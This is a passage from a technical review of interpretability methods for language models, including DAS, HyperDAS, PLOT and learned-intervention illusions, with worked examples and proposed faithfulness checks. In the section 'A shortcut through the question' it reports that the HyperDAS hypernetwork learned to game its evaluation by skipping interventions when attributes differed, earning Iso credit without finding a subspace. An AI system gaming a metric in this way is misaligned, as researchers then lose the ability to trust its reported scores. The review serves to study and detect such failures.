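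In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) address the choice of layer without training DAS everywhere. For each concept, they record how the correct output changes when the concept takes its value from the counterfactual input. For each candidate location, they record how the network's output changes when they swap the activations there. They then pair concepts with locations whose swaps have similar effects, using optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. This step needs no gradient descent. They test the best matches individually and train DAS only at the location that performs best.

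Chang and colleagues tried this on a small recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers. The runtime of DAS fell from 54.7 to 15.2 seconds, a factor of 3.6, while accuracy stayed at 99.1%. They also tried it on Gemma-2-2B with multiple-choice questions, where the concepts were the position and letter of the correct option. The guided version was 20 times faster, taking 25.3 minutes instead of the 509.6 minutes needed to train DAS at all 26 layers. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.5%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

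In the Gemma experiment, Chang and colleagues searched over layers, but only at the last token of the prompt. HyperDAS instead searches over tokens at a fixed layer. A researcher could in principle choose the layer with PLOT and the tokens with HyperDAS, but Chang and colleagues did not test this combination or use RAVEL. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), a study of how to diagnose such alignments, still uses the older approach of training DAS at each candidate layer and token position, with five epochs for each.

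Muratore and Mathis (2026) report the newest RAVEL results in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. They aim to reduce the labeled data needed by DAS, MDAS and HyperDAS, which all require the correct counterfactual answer for every training pair. Muratore and Mathis instead write down the possible answers and a rule for when the answer should change, and take their training targets from the probabilities the target model assigns to those answers. On MIB's multiple-choice tasks, this worked about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training.

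On RAVEL, however, the method scored lower than DAS for every target model and attribute tested. Muratore and Mathis attribute this to the target model spreading its probabilities over many possible answers. They describe the choice of tokens and the source of the labels as independent problems, so a hypernetwork like the one in HyperDAS could in principle learn from the same kind of targets.

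## How to tell whether the interventions reveal or inject information

An intervention can make the target model answer "France" without changing the activations from which the model normally reads the country. The more flexible the method, the greater this risk. HyperDAS trains a large network to make the target model produce particular outputs, and that network may learn to force them. An interpretation is faithful only if it describes what the target model itself computes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that training can reward methods like theirs for gaming the evaluation, and they encountered one clear case of this in their own work.

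### A shortcut through the question

In the paper's example, the base prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", the counterfactual prompt is "I love Paris", and the description specifies latitude. Swapping the latitude should leave the answer as "Austria".

The hypernetwork reads the target model's activations for the base prompt, so it can detect when the prompt asks for one attribute, such as country, and the description names another, such as latitude. Without a safeguard, it learned not to intervene when the attributes differ, which gets full credit on Iso without separating latitude from country. When the attributes match, swapping the entire vector is enough, because that example doesn't test any other attribute. A method could therefore score well on both Cause and Iso without finding a subspace for any attribute.

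Sun and colleagues introduced the mask on the base prompt to block this shortcut. Here it covers everything from the word "country" onwards.

The words before the mask may still hint at the attribute. A prompt that begins "People in Vienna" is more likely to be about language than latitude. Such hints were probably weak in the city data, since the version of HyperDAS that could only swap entire vectors almost never intervened. The mask also limits how a user can word new prompts. In "The official language of Vienna is", the attribute comes before the city, so the same rule would also hide the city.

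### Reading from one token and writing to another

The symmetric variant of HyperDAS assumes that the best token for reading a concept is also the best for writing it.

In contrast, for cities with three-token names, the asymmetric variant took the new value from the last token of the name in at least 95% of counterfactual prompts but favored the second-to-last token in the base prompt. The symmetric variant favored the last token in both.

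At the second-to-last token, the target model has processed only part of the name, so it may not have identified the city yet. Writing "France" there can still change the answer, because later positions can read from that token through attention. As with the curly braces at layer 29, a successful intervention doesn't show that later layers normally read a country from that token.

A more favorable explanation is that the model may recognize many cities from the first two tokens and store the country at both positions. If so, reading from the second-to-last token should also work, and a researcher could test this by forcing HyperDAS to use that token in both prompts. The asymmetry isn't necessary for a good score on cities, where the symmetric variant did slightly better, but the variant with the best average score fails the symmetry criterion.

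### A new intervention for every pair of prompts

DAS must use one matrix R for all prompt pairs. If thousands of swaps succeed with the same R, the subspace must capture something the prompts have in common. HyperDAS can change both the tokens and the subspace for each pair, so each success shows only that some intervention works for that pair. It also selected several tokens in 53% of cases, while MDAS always used one.

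Two earlier results suggest that this freedom matters less than it might seem. Any two subspaces from one trained HyperDAS share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. The version without cross-attention, which has one subspace per description, still beat MDAS by nine points on cities. After snapping, HyperDAS is also limited to inserting values from a real counterfactual run.

*HyperSteer*, a steering method by Sun and colleagues, who are much the same team, uses a similar hypernetwork without these limits. It is designed to change the target model's behavior rather than interpret it. On Gemma-2-2B, its best version scored 0.608 out of 2 on unseen instructions, compared with 0.373 for a version that couldn't read the prompt or the activations. On familiar instructions, the best version scored 0.742, about the same as putting the instruction in the prompt (0.731).

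A hypernetwork of this kind can therefore control a model's output without locating a concept inside it, so control over the output is weak evidence of a faithful interpretation. This doesn't mean that HyperDAS works the same way, because *HyperSteer*, unlike HyperDAS, can add any vector.

### Dormant pathways

Several outside studies examine how learned interventions can mislead. None of those discussed here reports testing HyperDAS, so their results apply to it only by inference.

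*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives a number x, computes the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is always x. The first coordinate has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the network relies only on the third.

Let the base input be 1 and the counterfactual input 5, with hidden vectors (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the base vector to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the counterfactual input, although the third coordinate hasn't changed. The swap carries the difference between the two inputs from the first coordinate into the second, which is normally dormant.

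Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the missing name, "Mary", in sentences where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to the other person. They used DAS to find a single direction in one of the model's feed-forward layers. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's entire hidden activation increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

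The results were more reassuring in the residual stream, where HyperDAS intervenes. A DAS direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because every update to a token position passes through it. But they studied the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, while HyperDAS usually intervenes earlier, at the city's name. By layer 15, the model may already have copied information about Vienna from "nna" to later tokens, so the argument applies less well to HyperDAS.

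Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger, Huang, Potts and their co-authors replied in 2024 that well-supported cases of this kind can be evidence of latent causal structure rather than an illusion, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). The small network gives them some support. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden coordinates turns the "illusory" direction into the faithful one, so the distinction there is artificial. But in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. The disagreement is partly about what counts as structure. A pathway that ordinary prompts never activate is the wrong explanation for someone who wants to know how the model answers those prompts.

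### When part of a vector does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz leave the question of what counts as an illusion open and measure how much of an effect the network itself produces. Their reference is whole-state patching, which involves no learning. Let Δ be the difference between the counterfactual vector and the base vector, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to each coordinate. The output here is the log odds of the counterfactual answer over the original one. To a first approximation, the effects are

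effect of whole-state patching = w · Δ

effect of swapping along a direction d of length one = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Suppose that Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along the first axis, the only one on which the two inputs' vectors differ. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w, roughly (0.924, 0.383), has an effect of 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207, and it moves the vector by 0.354 on the second axis, where the two inputs don't differ. Swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, and the two effects add up to 1.

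Swapping part of a vector can therefore have a larger effect than swapping all of it, because the partial swap leaves out a component that would have counteracted the change in the output. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is another example of the dormant pathway.

DAS and HyperDAS both use a cross-entropy loss, which favors such directions because it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with one direction in fourteen models. At the last state before the output, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. Inside six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained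 DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching instead.

HyperDAS probably has some of this excess too, but how much is hard to predict. Many of its training examples require the answer to stay the same, which should discourage some of the directions that force a new answer. An excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also had a larger effect than whole-state patching (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

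### Maps that fit any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if DAS can use any reversible function instead of a rotation, some function will perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that every layer can lead to every possible output. Unless the function is restricted, a perfect alignment is therefore no evidence about how the network works.

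Their experiments show that training can find such functions in practice. They tested Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the same kind of sentence about two people that Makelov and colleagues used. Non-linear functions reached almost perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear functions came close to that accuracy only on the fully trained model.

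However, the proof shows only that a suitable function exists, not that training will find one that works on new data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test names was low.

HyperDAS falls between the linear and non-linear cases. For each prompt pair, it swaps a linear subspace, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But the hypernetwork chooses that subspace using a non-linear function of both prompts' activations, which makes the procedure more flexible than DAS. Its published scores also come from entities it had seen in training, so they lack the check that exposed the problem in the experiment with new names.

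### States that the model never produces

Combining parts of two vectors can create one that no real prompt would produce. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such shifts with three common methods, including Boundless DAS. A shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway. In one small network they constructed, an intervention changed the predicted class only by activating a unit that was inactive for every natural input.

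Grant and colleagues reduced the shift by adding a loss that pulls the patched vector towards the average of natural vectors with the intended values. In the Alpaca experiment with Boundless DAS, giving this loss a small weight reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. They caution that a smaller shift doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell which shifts are harmful.

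HyperDAS's task makes some shift unavoidable. A perfect country swap would change the country in Vienna's vector to France but keep German as the language and Vienna's latitude. Few real cities, if any, combine these values, so the additional loss would often have no natural vectors to average.

### Checks to run

Five checks can separate these possibilities. Sun and colleagues report part of one, the comparison with a fixed subspace.

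**Whole-state patching at the chosen tokens.** This test copies the entire vector between the token pairs that HyperDAS selects after snapping. It should use only examples in which the answer should change, because whole-state patching also replaces the attributes that the other examples protect. If the model now answers "France", it does pass the country on through these tokens. If only HyperDAS produces "France", the effect depends on the learned directions, and the choice of tokens isn't evidence of where the model keeps the country. Log odds should be compared as well as accuracy, because accuracy can't show which method has the stronger effect when both get every answer right. The test matters most for the braces and the second-to-last name tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend repeating the swap together with one other part of the prompt, because some locations have an effect only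 in combination.

One test is to train HyperDAS with the same labels on a copy of the target model with random weights. That copy contains no facts about cities, so a high Cause score would mean that HyperDAS can supply the answers itself. A low score is less conclusive, because HyperDAS may be able to force answers in a trained model in ways that don't work in a random one.

One test is to use a single fixed subspace for each concept. For the country, this means scaling the vectors v that HyperDAS generates to length one, averaging them over the training pairs, and using the result for every test pair. The vectors' signs must be aligned before averaging, because v and −v give the same reflection. If the scores stay about the same, the country has a stable subspace, whereas a collapse would mean that HyperDAS depended on fitting the subspace to each pair. A related test is retraining without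 cross-attention, which lowered HyperDAS's score on cities by about six points.

One test is to train and evaluate HyperDAS on RAVEL's Entity split, which holds out some entities for testing. A sharp drop in Cause would suggest that HyperDAS had memorized the training entities. A good score would rule out simple memorization but not the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. That excess also appears on held-out data, because a forced pathway can work just as well for a new city.

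Some Iso examples may succeed only because snapping left every base token alone. These examples don't test the subspace, so one check is to count them and recalculate Iso without them. Another is to compare how often HyperDAS intervenes when the answer should change and when it should not, using the same description. If the mask works, the two rates should be similar. If HyperDAS intervened in 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, it would probably still be detecting which attribute the prompt asks for.
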